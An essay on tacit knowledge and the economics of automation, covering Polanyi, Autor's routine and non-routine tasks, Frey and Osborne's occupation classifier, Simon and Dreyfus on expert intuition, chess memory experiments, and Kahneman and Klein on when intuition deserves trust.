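# When machines will match human intuition, and whether they must think as people do to get there

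## The two questions and the terms they need

Almost everyone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. They rely on what is usually called tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that a person uses in doing something but cannot fully put into words. Drivers use it when they turn left across oncoming traffic, and mathematicians use it when they sense which of several approaches to a proof is worth the next month's work.

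Such tasks are hard for computers, at least as programmers used them for most of their history. An ordinary program is a list of instructions that somebody has to write. If the people who are good at a task cannot explain how they do it, the programmer has nothing to write down. Economists and AI researchers have often concluded that machines would take decades to match people at this kind of work.

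Alongside the forecasts runs a dispute about means. Some expect machines to get there by acquiring something like human intuition, a judgment that comes quickly and without steps the person can report. Others expect machines to get there by methods that look nothing like it. (Whether there is more to intuition than learned recognition is itself in dispute: the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon thought not, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought so.)

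### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea's slogan comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". He had pointed out in an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), that any description you give of a friend will usually fit millions of other people, yet you could tell your friend from all of them at a glance. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 slides of facial features, such as eyes, lips and chins, and a witness would pick the closest matches to build up a likeness. Even then, the picture was only one clue among others. The witness would recognise the face but could not put that knowledge into a description or a picture.

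Polanyi's explanation is that when people recognise a face or ride a bicycle, they attend to the whole and rely on the parts (the set of the eyes, the small movements that keep the bicycle up) without attending to them. They know the parts only through what the parts contribute to the whole. If they turn their attention to the parts, they perform worse, as when a batsman looks at his bat instead of the ball and misplays the stroke.

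He also thought psychologists had observed the effect in the laboratory. In an experiment by Lazarus and McLeary, subjects saw a series of nonsense syllables and received an electric shock after some of them. They soon came to expect the shock when they saw those syllables, but answered incorrectly when asked which ones they were.

How much follows from this for machines? Less than the slogan suggests, I mean strictly: the claim concerns the person who performs the task.

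Polanyi said explicitly that others may find out what a performer cannot say. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. This is consistent with his view, because people could perform those acts before anyone had studied them. But he thought such studies would always be incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the separate acts must still discover the knack of combining them.

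The philosopher John Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi's account works better for some of the problems he applied it to than for others, and that Polanyi was wrong to see a common pattern in all of them. If Preston is right, a machine's success at recognizing faces may be a poor guide to how well it will do at mathematical proofs.

### Routine, non-routine and non-procedural

Economists used Polanyi's point to explain changes in wages and jobs. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked why demand for educated workers rose as computers spread. They based their answer on what computers do, starting with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. Computers had since become far cheaper and faster, but by this account they still executed stored instructions.

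Autor and colleagues call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is an example. They call a task non-routine if people do not understand its rules well enough to write them as computer code. Their examples are driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque.

A task is "routine" here if people can write down the whole procedure for doing it, which differs from the everyday meaning of the word. An elaborate tax calculation that somebody performs once in a lifetime is therefore routine, while driving the same road to work every morning is not.

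What counts as non-routine also changes over time. A task becomes routine as soon as somebody works out its rules, and the three economists said only that the need for explicit instructions appeared to be a binding constraint "at present". They mentioned neural networks in a footnote, as software under development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution. So if written rules are the only way to get a machine to do anything, the claim that machines cannot do non-routine tasks is nearly true by definition. Nearly all the later argument is about whether written rules are the only way.

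A decade later, Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to this obstacle, which is that people cannot program a computer to carry out a process they do not explicitly understand. He based his case for slow progress on it. His examples include breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl and identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse. His claim is stronger than Polanyi's because it holds only if the rules are unknown to engineers and to science at large, not just to the person cracking the egg.

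Problem solving is "non-procedural" when no known list of steps leads to the answer. Long division is procedural because anyone who follows the steps correctly gets the result. Autor's examples of non-procedural problem solving include proving a theorem that nobody has proved and developing a hypothesis to explain a poorly understood phenomenon. Recognising a friend is different because people do it reliably even though they cannot say how, whereas a mathematician working on an open problem has no reliable method and may fail for years.

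The definition has to exclude lists of steps that nobody could finish. In chess, "examine every possible continuation to the end of the game" is a clear instruction, and following it would in principle find the best move, but no computer could come close to finishing.

### Three ways to make a program do a task

The oldest way is to write the rules. Autor says a programmer must first fully understand the sequence of steps, then write a program that makes the machine simulate them. Payroll and alphabetical sorting work like this. Early AI researchers tried to extend the method to professional skill. Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, takes "expert systems" as typical of AI from the 1950s to the 1980s. To build these systems, programmers turned a specialist's explanation of how to do the job into rules.

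Another way is search, in which the program generates possible moves or steps and examines where they lead before choosing one. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million possibilities a second. Its builders had to give it the rules of chess and a way to score the positions it reached, but they did not need to know how Kasparov chose a move. The scoring can still depend on tacit knowledge, because good players struggle to explain what makes an unfinished game promising.

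The remaining way is to train a neural network, which is essentially a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. It takes in a picture and produces an answer, which is useless at first. The training procedure compares this answer with the right one and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions over many pictures, the network may give good answers for pictures it wasn't trained on.

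Susskind describes a system that uses 129,450 past cases to judge from a photograph whether a patch of discoloured skin is cancerous, about as accurately as dermatologists do. He says it searches those cases for similar ones, which is slightly imprecise. Training adjusted the numbers in the system's neural network to fit the old pictures, and the system does not look them up again when it judges a new one.

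Training can also work by trial and reward, which requires a way to keep score but not a set of right answers. A program learning a video game this way starts by pressing buttons more or less at random. Choices that tend to come before a rise in the score then become more likely.

These methods require different things of people. Someone who writes rules must be able to state how to do the task. Someone who sets up a search must state the permitted steps and what counts as a good result. Someone who trains a network needs examples or a score, and may not know how the task is done at all. Polanyi's observation therefore applies directly to written rules and only indirectly to the other methods. A witness who can't describe a friend's face can still provide examples by marking which of a thousand photographs show the friend.

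One drawback, which Susskind credits Autor with pointing out, is that the newest machines are opaque, and it is hard to state the rules they follow. Builders who get round their inability to explain a skill by training a network may end up with a machine they cannot fully explain either.

### When, and by what means

When machines will match people is a separate question from how they will do it. Someone could think that machines need something like human intuition and that training will soon give it to them. Someone else might think that machines can do without intuition but still expect a long wait, perhaps because robot hands are clumsy, or because scoring the results of the work is too expensive for them to be used in training.

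The two questions are connected because many of the slower forecasts assume that a machine has to follow the rules people follow. If it does, and people cannot state those rules, then the date depends on how fast anyone can work them out. Susskind replies that a machine's rules need not resemble human ones at all. If he is right, the fact that a skill is tacit is not much of a guide to when a machine will have it.

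A good test score is direct evidence about when machines will match human intuition, but it gives little evidence about how they will do it, because quite different processes can produce the same answers.

### What it means to match

"Match" is ambiguous too, and people who appear to disagree about whether a machine has matched a human driver or doctor may mean different things by the word. The weakest sense is equal results on average. A more demanding sense is equal results on unusual cases, where an average can hide a large gap.

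Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person and a machine each make 10,000 left turns, of which 100 are unusual because, for example, a funeral procession is passing or a police officer is waving cars through a red light. The person makes 20 mistakes on the ordinary turns and 10 on the unusual ones. The machine makes 10 on the ordinary turns and 20 on the unusual ones. Each makes 30 mistakes in total, so their averages match, but on unusual turns the machine fails one time in five and the person one time in ten. In a town where unusual turns are five times as common, the person would make about 69 mistakes in 10,000 turns and the machine about 110, at the same rates. Their averages matched in the first town partly because unusual turns were rare there.

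"Unusual" is also relative to experience. A stop sign half covered in snow is ordinary to a driver from Winnipeg, but it may be very different from anything in the training examples of a system developed in Arizona.

The third sense is sameness of inner process, meaning that the machine gets its answer the way a person does. A machine can be useful without this. Autor and colleagues called it a fallacy to assume that a computer must reproduce all the functions of a human to take over a task. They noted that cash machines had replaced much of what bank tellers did, though the machines could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. But a cash machine does only part of a teller's job, so it does not match the teller in results either.

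A pocket calculator is a clearer example. Someone multiplying 47 by 36 on paper remembers that seven sixes are 42, writes down the 2, carries the 4 and goes on. A typical calculator turns the digits into patterns of ones and zeros, then shifts and adds those patterns to get the product, without using a times table. Its results are better than a person's on average, and also on awkward problems with long numbers and a carry in every column, where a tired person would make mistakes. So a machine can match or even beat people in the first two senses without working as they do.

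How much a machine's method differs from a person's depends on the level of detail at which the two are compared. Autor describes a computer that processes a payroll as using "nearly identical procedures" to those of the clerks who did the work before it. That is right if the procedure is to multiply the hours by the wage and then take off the tax, but plainly wrong if the comparison is between circuits and brain cells. Anyone who claims that a machine does or does not think as people do therefore has to specify the level they mean.

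A difference in process can also show up in the mistakes a machine makes at the limits of its ability. On many cheap calculators, dividing 1 by 3 and then multiplying by 3 gives 0.9999999, because the calculator stores only a limited number of digits. A child who understands thirds would not make that mistake, but might well get 47 times 36 wrong.

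## The case that progress would take decades

The argument for slow progress is that a machine can do a task only if somebody gives it explicit rules. For a great many tasks, nobody can state the rules, so people will keep those tasks until somebody finds the rules.

"Until somebody finds the rules" could mean next year. The argument implies a wait of decades only if finding the rules is slow work, and the economists who made it had decent grounds for thinking so. In 2003, Autor and colleagues quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who had written in 1999 that reasoning programs still showed little or no common sense, and that idioms, metaphors and ungrammatical sentences derailed language programs. Speech recognition software of the time could pick out words and short phrases but managed only rudimentary conversation.

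Autor later offered a reason why the rules should be hardest to find for the very things people find easy. People developed arithmetic and logic as tools for formal problems, so they already had the procedures in writing. Perception, physical flexibility and common sense evolved. Nobody designed them, so there is no design to consult, and anyone who wants to formalise them has to reverse-engineer an ability that people use without noticing. (Roboticists know the pattern as Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.)

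All of this supports the second premise. The first premise, that a machine needs somebody to give it rules, got much less defence, I think because it seemed simply to describe what a computer is.

### "Cannot" or "not as well"

The strong version of this conclusion is that machines can do routine tasks but not non-routine ones, and the weak version is that they are better at routine tasks than at non-routine ones. Susskind found that economists use both versions, often in the same paper, though they mostly assume the strong one in their formal models.

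The 2003 paper shows how easily that happens. In words, Autor and colleagues assume only that computers substitute for people more readily in routine tasks. Then they write the economy's output, Q, as

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is the routine work that people do, L_N is the non-routine work that people do, C is computers, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much the non-routine work counts. Because C stands next to L_R, a unit of computing can replace a unit of routine work outright. It cannot replace any L_N at all. If people stopped doing non-routine work, L_N would be zero and so would output, however many computers there were. That is the strong reading in algebra. The three economists picked this form because it was easy to work with, and said that the weak assumption was all their model really required.

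Here too, their "at present" makes the claim a description of the computers of 2003 rather than a forecast. The phrase was easy to lose, and it does not appear in the headline of MIT News' *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write*, a report on a book that Levy and Murnane developed from the same work.

The weak reading is more likely to be true, but it is little help in predicting when machines will match people, because it compares only how well a machine does on two kinds of task. A machine could be worse at driving than at payroll and still be better than people at both.

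### The left turn and the chair

That book, *The New Division of Labor* (2004), has the argument's best-known example, a bakery truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. In a passage Susskind quotes, Levy and Murnane grant that a programmer could get the information into the machine, starting with a video camera and other sensors, but they worry about how to use it. So many factors go into the turn that they find it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would replicate what the driver does.

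Intuitive judgments are hard to write down as rules. For a driver waiting to turn across traffic, one rule might be to turn if the nearest oncoming car is more than six seconds away. But that car may be speeding up, or the road may be wet. Its driver may have slowed down to let a truck through, or because she is about to turn off herself. Each exception needs another rule, which has exceptions too.

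Still, Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine somebody discovering rules that would reproduce the driver's behaviour. To conclude from this that no machine will make this turn, you need the first premise again, plus the assumption that a machine has to turn the way the driver does.

By 2014 machine learning had made the first premise much harder to take for granted. Autor contrasted machine learning with written rules, using the example of recognising a chair. Suppose an engineer decides that a chair has legs, arms, a seat and a back. The program will then reject every chair without arms and every chair that stands on a solid base. If the engineer relaxes the list, for example by making the back optional, the program accepts tables. However the engineer adjusts the list, the program will probably accept many things that aren't chairs or reject many that are. A child at primary school makes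 few such mistakes, and nobody can say what the child knows that is missing from the list.

A program trained on labelled pictures avoids the list, because nobody has to define a chair for it. It may even recognise chairs that differ somewhat in shape and material from those in its examples.

But Autor thought this might still miss something. A chair is an object made for a person to sit on. A toilet and a traffic cone both look a bit like chairs, but a person can rule out the cone as a comfortable seat by comparing its shape with that of the human body. Autor drew on Grabner and colleagues, who had argued in 2011 that people recognise chairs partly by this kind of reasoning. A program might be unable to infer what an object is for from any number of pictures. Autor was also unsure whether a program that could reason about sitting would be any help with recognising bicycles, which involves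 judging whether a person could balance on the object while moving.

I find this persuasive about labelled pictures, which may leave out an object's purpose, but much less so about learning from examples in general. A system can also train on text, and people have written a great deal about what chairs are for.

Autor found the machine learning of 2014 inconsistent. It was sometimes uncannily accurate, usually only so-so, and occasionally unfathomable. IBM's Watson beat champion players at the quiz game *Jeopardy!*, but in the same match it answered a question about US cities with Toronto. A Google team used 16,000 processors to pick out cats in YouTube images, but one of the selected images looked to Autor more like a pair of coffee cups. He told readers to treat these systems as prototypes, since the software, hardware and data were all improving fast.

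He also reported that computer scientists disagreed about how far machine learning would improve. Some expected it to approach or exceed human capabilities as computing power and training databases grew. Others suspected that it would only ever be right on average and would keep missing many of the most important and informative exceptions. Both camps expected high average scores, so only results on the exceptions could settle the disagreement.

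Autor did not say which camp would turn out to be right, and his paper gives no date by which a machine would recognise chairs, or do anything else, as well as a person. He did write that the challenges "remain immense", but the phrase "coming decades", near the end of the paper, is part of a forecast about jobs. He expected a good number of middle-skill jobs, such as radiology technician, electrician and plumber, to persist over that period because they mix routine and non-routine tasks that employers cannot separate without a loss of quality. When a software company separates such tasks, for example, a caller may reach a technician who knows only what is on the screen. The forecast could be right even if machines learned many of the individual tasks quickly.

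### Seventy occupations and a classifier

People usually turn to *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) for something closer to a timetable. Frey, an Oxford economist, and Osborne, an Oxford machine-learning researcher, started from the same division between routine and non-routine tasks but no longer believed that it marked the limit of what computers could do. They argued that it was already largely possible to automate almost any task, given enough data, unless the task ran into one of a few engineering bottlenecks. Engineers needed a measure of success that a machine could apply. In translation, for instance, the United Nations supplied documents that experts had already translated into six languages, and engineers could score a program's output against those.

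To find out how many jobs the bottlenecks protected, they took descriptions of 702 occupations from O*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor. Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt most sure about. For each, they asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the job's tasks if the data were available. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought all its tasks could be automated, and a 0 otherwise.

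They then described every occupation with nine scores from the same database. Three concern perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job means working in a cramped space), two concern creative intelligence (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four concern social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others). Example tasks anchor the scores. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates at speed is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is high.

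A statistical classifier learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the labels went with the scores. For each occupation it estimates a number f, which you can think of as "automatability", and turns it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of one half, an f of 2 gives about 0.88, and an f of −2 gives about 0.12. The method used to estimate f is a Gaussian process, which assumes roughly that occupations with similar scores have similar values of f. A score can matter a lot in some occupations and hardly at all in others, because the method does not assume a straight-line relation. For an occupation unlike any of the 70, the estimated probability moves towards one half.

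To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations, tested it on the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1, it averaged 0.894, while a simpler linear model averaged 0.827. The classifier's score is good, but it measures agreement with the researchers' own labels. If the researchers made systematic errors about what machines could do, the classifier would have learned those errors and still scored well.

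Applied to all 702 occupations, the model put 47% of US employment in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7, which Frey and Osborne called high risk. Another 19% fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% fell below 0.3. The occupations covered about 138 million jobs, so about 65 million were at high risk. Frey and Osborne said these jobs were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to predict how many would actually disappear, and they left out any new jobs the technology might create.

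The best-known number in this literature is a claim about how much machines could soon do. The case for decades of delay rests on the bottlenecks described in the rest of the same paper.

Robots could not yet pick out objects reliably in a cluttered room, handle irregular ones, or recover after dropping something. Frey and Osborne thought engineers were unlikely to solve these problems fully in the next decade or two, though they could sometimes avoid them by simplifying the task or its surroundings. A program can produce novelty without much difficulty, they said, but creative work also requires some way to tell good novelty from bad, and people cannot state their creative values clearly enough to encode them. Social intelligence is hard to program for a similar reason, because conversation relies on a lot of common sense that people find difficult to articulate. Programs entered in the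 Loebner Prize, an annual competition for conversing in text, had so far failed to convince the judges that they were human.

The last two bottlenecks are another form of Polanyi's problem. Frey and Osborne no longer thought that people must be able to say how they do a task for a machine to do it. But they still thought that people must be able to say what a good result is, or supply the background knowledge, and they expected automation to be delayed where people could not.

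They therefore predicted two waves. Computers would first take over factory production, most work in transport, logistics and office support, and a good deal of sales, service and construction work. A "technological plateau" would follow, with slow gains in jobs such as maintenance and repair as robots became better at perception and handling. The second wave would reach managers, scientists, teachers and artists, and would depend mainly on engineers overcoming the creative and social bottlenecks.

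Dexterity is a less important bottleneck in the data than in the text. Occupations in the high-risk group average 36 on manual dexterity, compared with only 22 in the low-risk group. Originality shows the opposite pattern, averaging 32 in the high-risk group and 51 in the low-risk group. The classifier rated occupations as safe mostly because they required original ideas and dealing with people.

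### The tasks that machines took anyway

Susskind checked what had become of the economists' examples of non-routine work. In 2003 they had named driving through city traffic, reading the handwriting on a cheque, and medical diagnosis. A type of driverless car appeared two years later. By 2018 machines could read handwriting in several ways, and medical diagnosis by machine was a thriving field. In 2013 Autor and the economist David Dorn named taking orders and waiting at tables, and later that year two American restaurant chains announced they were installing 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. In 2015 Autor named identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and an app for this was available by the end of that year.

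Some of these counterexamples are better than others. Handwriting is the clearest, since the machine does the task that the economists named. The bird app works from a photograph, which provides more information than a glimpse. Customers type their own orders into the tablets, and someone still has to serve the food. Susskind also mentions personal care, citing evidence that includes Paro, a therapeutic robot seal, but comforting people is only part of looking after them. He acknowledges that the early driverless cars had a low level of autonomy, and his evidence in 2018 was only that nearly all the big manufacturers were developing them.

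A single counterexample is enough, though, to refute the strong reading, that machines cannot do non-routine tasks. If reading a scrawled cheque is a non-routine task, then machines that read such cheques are a counterexample.

Defenders reply that the tasks were more routine than anyone had realised. Susskind finds this reply in Autor's later papers and in a 2016 paper by Dana Remus and Frank Levy on whether robots can be lawyers. A judge, for example, may not experience deciding a case as routine, because the procedure behind the decision is tacit. But a program that learns from past cases can turn that procedure into a mathematical combination of the features of a case, and use it to predict the next decision. On this view, machines still need rules, and learning is a new way of finding them.

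This may well be what happens in some cases, but the reply is costly for anyone who wants a forecast. In 2003 you could sort tasks in advance by asking whether anybody could write down the procedure, and the sorting told you which tasks were safe for the time being. If a task can turn out to have been routine all along, you learn which kind it was only once a machine has done it. The argument survives and stops predicting anything. (Susskind himself thinks that the machines often follow rules quite unlike people's, in which case the reply is also false for those tasks.)

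He adds that the prediction may even be backwards for some tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the future. People often can't explain judgments they make that quickly. Ng's suggestion is only a rule of thumb, but it implies that face recognition would be automated early, whereas the argument from unstated rules implies it would be automated late.

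Frey and Osborne's order of waves also conflicts with a more recent ranking. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) had language models score about 19,000 work tasks on four traits that might make them easier or harder to automate. Management, science and engineering came out as the most exposed occupations, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Frey and Osborne had put most managers and scientists in the safest group and a substantial share of construction work at high risk. Schaal's scores are also judgments, though made by language models, and they measure how automatable work is in principle, so they can't show that the earlier order was wrong. But they do show how far informed opinion can move in twelve years. Schaal still counts tacit knowledge as an obstacle, but as one of several, along with factors such as how much digital training data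 a task has.

### Autor in 2026

Autor now uses Polanyi's distinction for a different purpose. In *LAIbor Economics* (2026), a set of lecture slides dated 11 March, he asks what distinguishes artificial intelligence from "trad computing". Under the question he puts Polanyi's line about knowing more than we can tell, then contrasts explicit knowledge with tacit knowledge. The slide is terse, but the natural reading is that traditional computing needed explicit knowledge and that AI can also work with tacit knowledge, which would make the old barrier a limit on traditional computing only. He then asks where AI will substitute for workers and where it will complement them, and lists "bottlenecks vs. feedback loops" as two views of the matter.

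That is far from "cannot currently be computerized", but it is not a claim that machines have caught up with people. Autor told the interviewer Sara Frueh that January, in remarks excerpted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Jobs Interview with David Autor* (2026), that at least half of workers were using AI in their jobs, many without their employer's knowledge. That is not a claim that machines have caught up either, since people can make heavy use of a tool that is much worse than they are at most of what they do.

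People still cite him for the older argument. MIT SHASS's *Why AI can't replicate the experienced executive's gut instinct* (2026), a notice from his university, reports that an August 2026 Forbes article cited his research and Polanyi's paradox to support the view that AI cannot mimic an experienced executive's intuition.

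## Whether expert intuition is more than learned recognition

Whether a machine could have an experienced executive's gut instinct depends on what gut instinct is. Herbert Simon thought it was quite ordinary. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), he imagined a gourmet cook in Singapore whose friend asks how long to leave a dish in the oven. The cook answers, then adds that she has no systematic rules for this and just uses her intuition, which is all a matter of experience.

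Herbert Simon wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, when an expert judges a dish, something about it acts as a cue that reminds her of what she learned from earlier dishes, and so she knows what to say.

He used Polanyi's example of a friend whose face you know but can't describe, and found nothing mysterious in it. People have no conscious access to the process by which they recognise anything, so an expert can't explain a judgment that came from recognition. On this view, being unable to explain a judgment is not evidence of a faculty beyond recognition.

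### Five seconds at a chessboard

The best-known evidence comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players think ahead, and found no large differences. Masters examined about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but better ones. Masters stood out when he showed them a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. They took positions from games between strong players, and the middle-game positions had 24 to 26 pieces. Each player looked at a position for five seconds, then a partition hid it and he set up what he could remember on an empty board. Chase and Simon also used scrambled boards, with the pieces from real positions placed on random squares.

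On the real middle-game positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. On the scrambled boards, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master's memory was better only for the kinds of arrangement that come up in chess.

Knowing the games hardly helped him place the pieces. In a further test with nine new positions, he recognised four, each within a second. He placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those four and 79% in the other five.

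Chase and Simon proposed that players remember groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Short-term memory has room for only about five items, but an item can be a whole familiar group, such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it. A master who sees 20 pieces as five groups of four can therefore remember them all without having a larger short-term memory than anyone else. Chase and Simon timed the players and treated a pause of two seconds or more between pieces as the boundary between groups.

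The 1973 memory test included only one master, and each player saw only two scrambled middle-game boards. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on scrambled boards. The chunks have held up better than the original account of memory. Gobet and Simon repeated the work in *Expert Chess Memory* and confirmed the two-second boundary, but their masters used much larger chunks than the 1973 master did. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* points out that masters can also recall several boards shown one after another, which is hard to reconcile with a memory that holds only five chunks.

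Simon and his colleagues estimated that a chess master stores about 50,000 patterns, roughly the number of words an educated person knows. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this too high. He suggested that one stored pattern could serve for both White and Black, which would halve the number, and that it could serve anywhere on the board, which would reduce the number further.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this with mirror images. If you flip a position left to right, every piece still attacks and defends the same pieces, but the groups now stand on unfamiliar squares. A player who remembered only the relations between pieces should recall the flipped position just as well. Gobet and Simon wrote a program that learned up to 70,000 patterns from grandmasters' positions, then tested it on 50 new positions. Averaged over the different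 amounts of learning, it recalled 65% of the pieces in normal positions and 53% in flipped ones. The 25 human players they tested also recalled flipped positions less well. Gobet and Simon concluded that a pattern belongs to particular squares, and that the estimate of 50,000 patterns was about right.

### From remembering to choosing

If Simon is right, a machine can acquire intuition by acquiring patterns. He described the mechanism in terms of "productions", each of which pairs a condition with an action. For example, a production might link a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis to consider, or a weakness in an opponent's position to a move to consider. Simon called a large set of productions a sort of indexed encyclopedia.

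People don't have to write the encyclopedia by hand. Gobet and Simon's program learned its patterns from examples, without anyone asking a grandmaster what he looks for. Experts' inability to state their rules, which worried the economists, is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems. The remaining task is to collect enough patterns and attach the right responses to them.

That second step is where the evidence is thinnest, because remembering a position is not the same as knowing what to do in it. A program could rebuild boards as well as a master and still play terribly. To connect recognition with play, Simon pointed to exhibitions in which a master takes on many weaker players at once. The master moves quickly, with hardly any looking ahead, and by Simon's account plays only a little worse than in a tournament. This suggests that recognition does much of the work, but a master can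 make a lot of slightly inferior moves against weak opponents without anyone noticing. (Chess and Go programs later provided a much better test.)

### Hubert Dreyfus and the expert without rules

Hubert Dreyfus agreed with Simon that experts mostly see what to do rather than work it out. Simon thought they do this by matching cues to stored responses, but Dreyfus held that an expert responds to the whole situation, and that this response can't be reduced to a list of separate features and rules.

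He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how people get there in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Their five stages are easiest to follow with someone learning to drive:

- A novice follows rules about things that anyone can pick out, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
- An advanced beginner also goes by things that nobody has defined for her, such as the sound of a straining engine.
- A competent driver faces more details than she can attend to, so she chooses a goal and concentrates on what matters for it.
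- A proficient driver sees at once that she is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to decide whether to brake or just ease off.
- An expert's foot comes off the accelerator without her deciding anything.

If this is right, the builders of expert systems were wrong to ask experts for their rules. An expert pressed for rules gives the ones he remembers from when he was a beginner, so a program that follows them performs like a beginner.

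The brothers also ran their own experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The experiment had only one subject, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was consciously reasoning his way to each move. It isn't evidence against Simon, though, because he would have predicted fast recognition without conscious reasoning.

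Dreyfus's argument about relevance is a more serious objection to Simon. Someone betting on a horse race may look at the horses' ages and past results. But it might also matter that a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Any fact could matter in some race, so nobody can list the relevant ones beforehand.

Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, connected this with the frame problem in AI. When something in the world changes, a program that keeps a description of the world must determine which of its stored facts still hold. Checking all of them would take too long, and checking only the relevant ones requires a rule for deciding which are relevant. That rule won't suit every situation, so the program needs another rule for when to use the first, and so on.

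People have already decided what matters in chess, so they give a chess program no information about irrelevant details such as the colour of the opponent's shirt. An article on Dreyfus in Physics World describes this as putting a frame around a situation. It reports his conclusion that there is no "frame of all frames", and that more knowledge or computing power would not supply one.

According to Dreyfus, people don't need a method for finding the relevant facts because they are always already in a situation. They have bodies that get hungry and tired, and things they are in the middle of doing. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen doesn't sort through facts about the room to find the ones that bear on eating. Dreyfus disagrees completely with Simon here, because he thinks recognition requires a life that makes some things stand out.

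### Which of this applies to a trained network

The argument from the stages of skill applies to hand-written rules but hardly to trained networks. A network that learns from an expert's choices doesn't need the rules the expert remembers from her first lessons. If anything, Dreyfus's expert sounds like a network, which also responds to many features at once without consulting a list.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further and uses Dreyfus's ideas to argue in favor of machines. Cheng argues that if people could write readable rules that fully described a large language model, those rules would be an expert system, and that because expert systems are weaker than language models, no such rules can exist. But the failures of the 1980s show only that the rules people managed to write were too weak. A list of rules far too long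 for any team to write might do as well as the network. Cheng explains well why training succeeded where interviewing experts failed, but doesn't prove that rules can't capture the skill.

Relevance is a harder case. Training removes the need for a list, because a network learns from examples how much each feature counts, but examples can be ambiguous. Dreyfus and Dreyfus raised this objection to networks in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They said an intelligent network must treat new cases of the same type in the same way, and asked what counts as the same type. They thought a network would generalise as people do only if it shared people's needs and desires and had a similar body.

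Suppose a network learns from a thousand recordings of drivers slowing down for wet bends. The recordings are consistent with slowing down when the road shines and with slowing down when the tyres might slip. Dry leaves on a bend can be slippery but don't shine, so only the second rule would make the car slow down there. Anyone who has fallen off a bicycle knows to follow that rule.

The best reply is that more varied examples can teach what the bicycle accident taught. If some of the recordings show dry leaves, or ice that doesn't shine, they will fit one lesson but not the other, and training can favour the right one. A network may also learn some of this from text, as it may learn what chairs are for. Language models are at least some evidence against the strong claim that common sense requires a body, since they have none and can discuss wet roads sensibly.

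This leaves the weaker claim that a machine without a human life will sometimes generalise in ways no person would. That claim is a prediction about unusual cases, the same ones on which the computer scientists in Autor's 2014 paper disagreed.

### When human intuition deserves trust

So far both sides have assumed that expert intuition is worth having. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when it is. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals whose intuitions worked, while Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors of intuition. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

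Klein's view began with research on commanders at fires. He and his colleagues had expected them to choose between two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they saw a problem, and considered another option only if they couldn't fix the problem. Kahneman's view began with his time in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were practically worthless, but he remained just as confident in them.

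The two psychologists accepted Simon's definition of intuition as recognition and derived two conditions from it. The surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them. Learning them takes practice and good feedback, preferably while the person still remembers the judgment.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests did, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and identified the cues. Some cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers later turned the results into a course for new nurses. So the nurses' knowledge was tacit but could be put into words, a possibility Polanyi had allowed.

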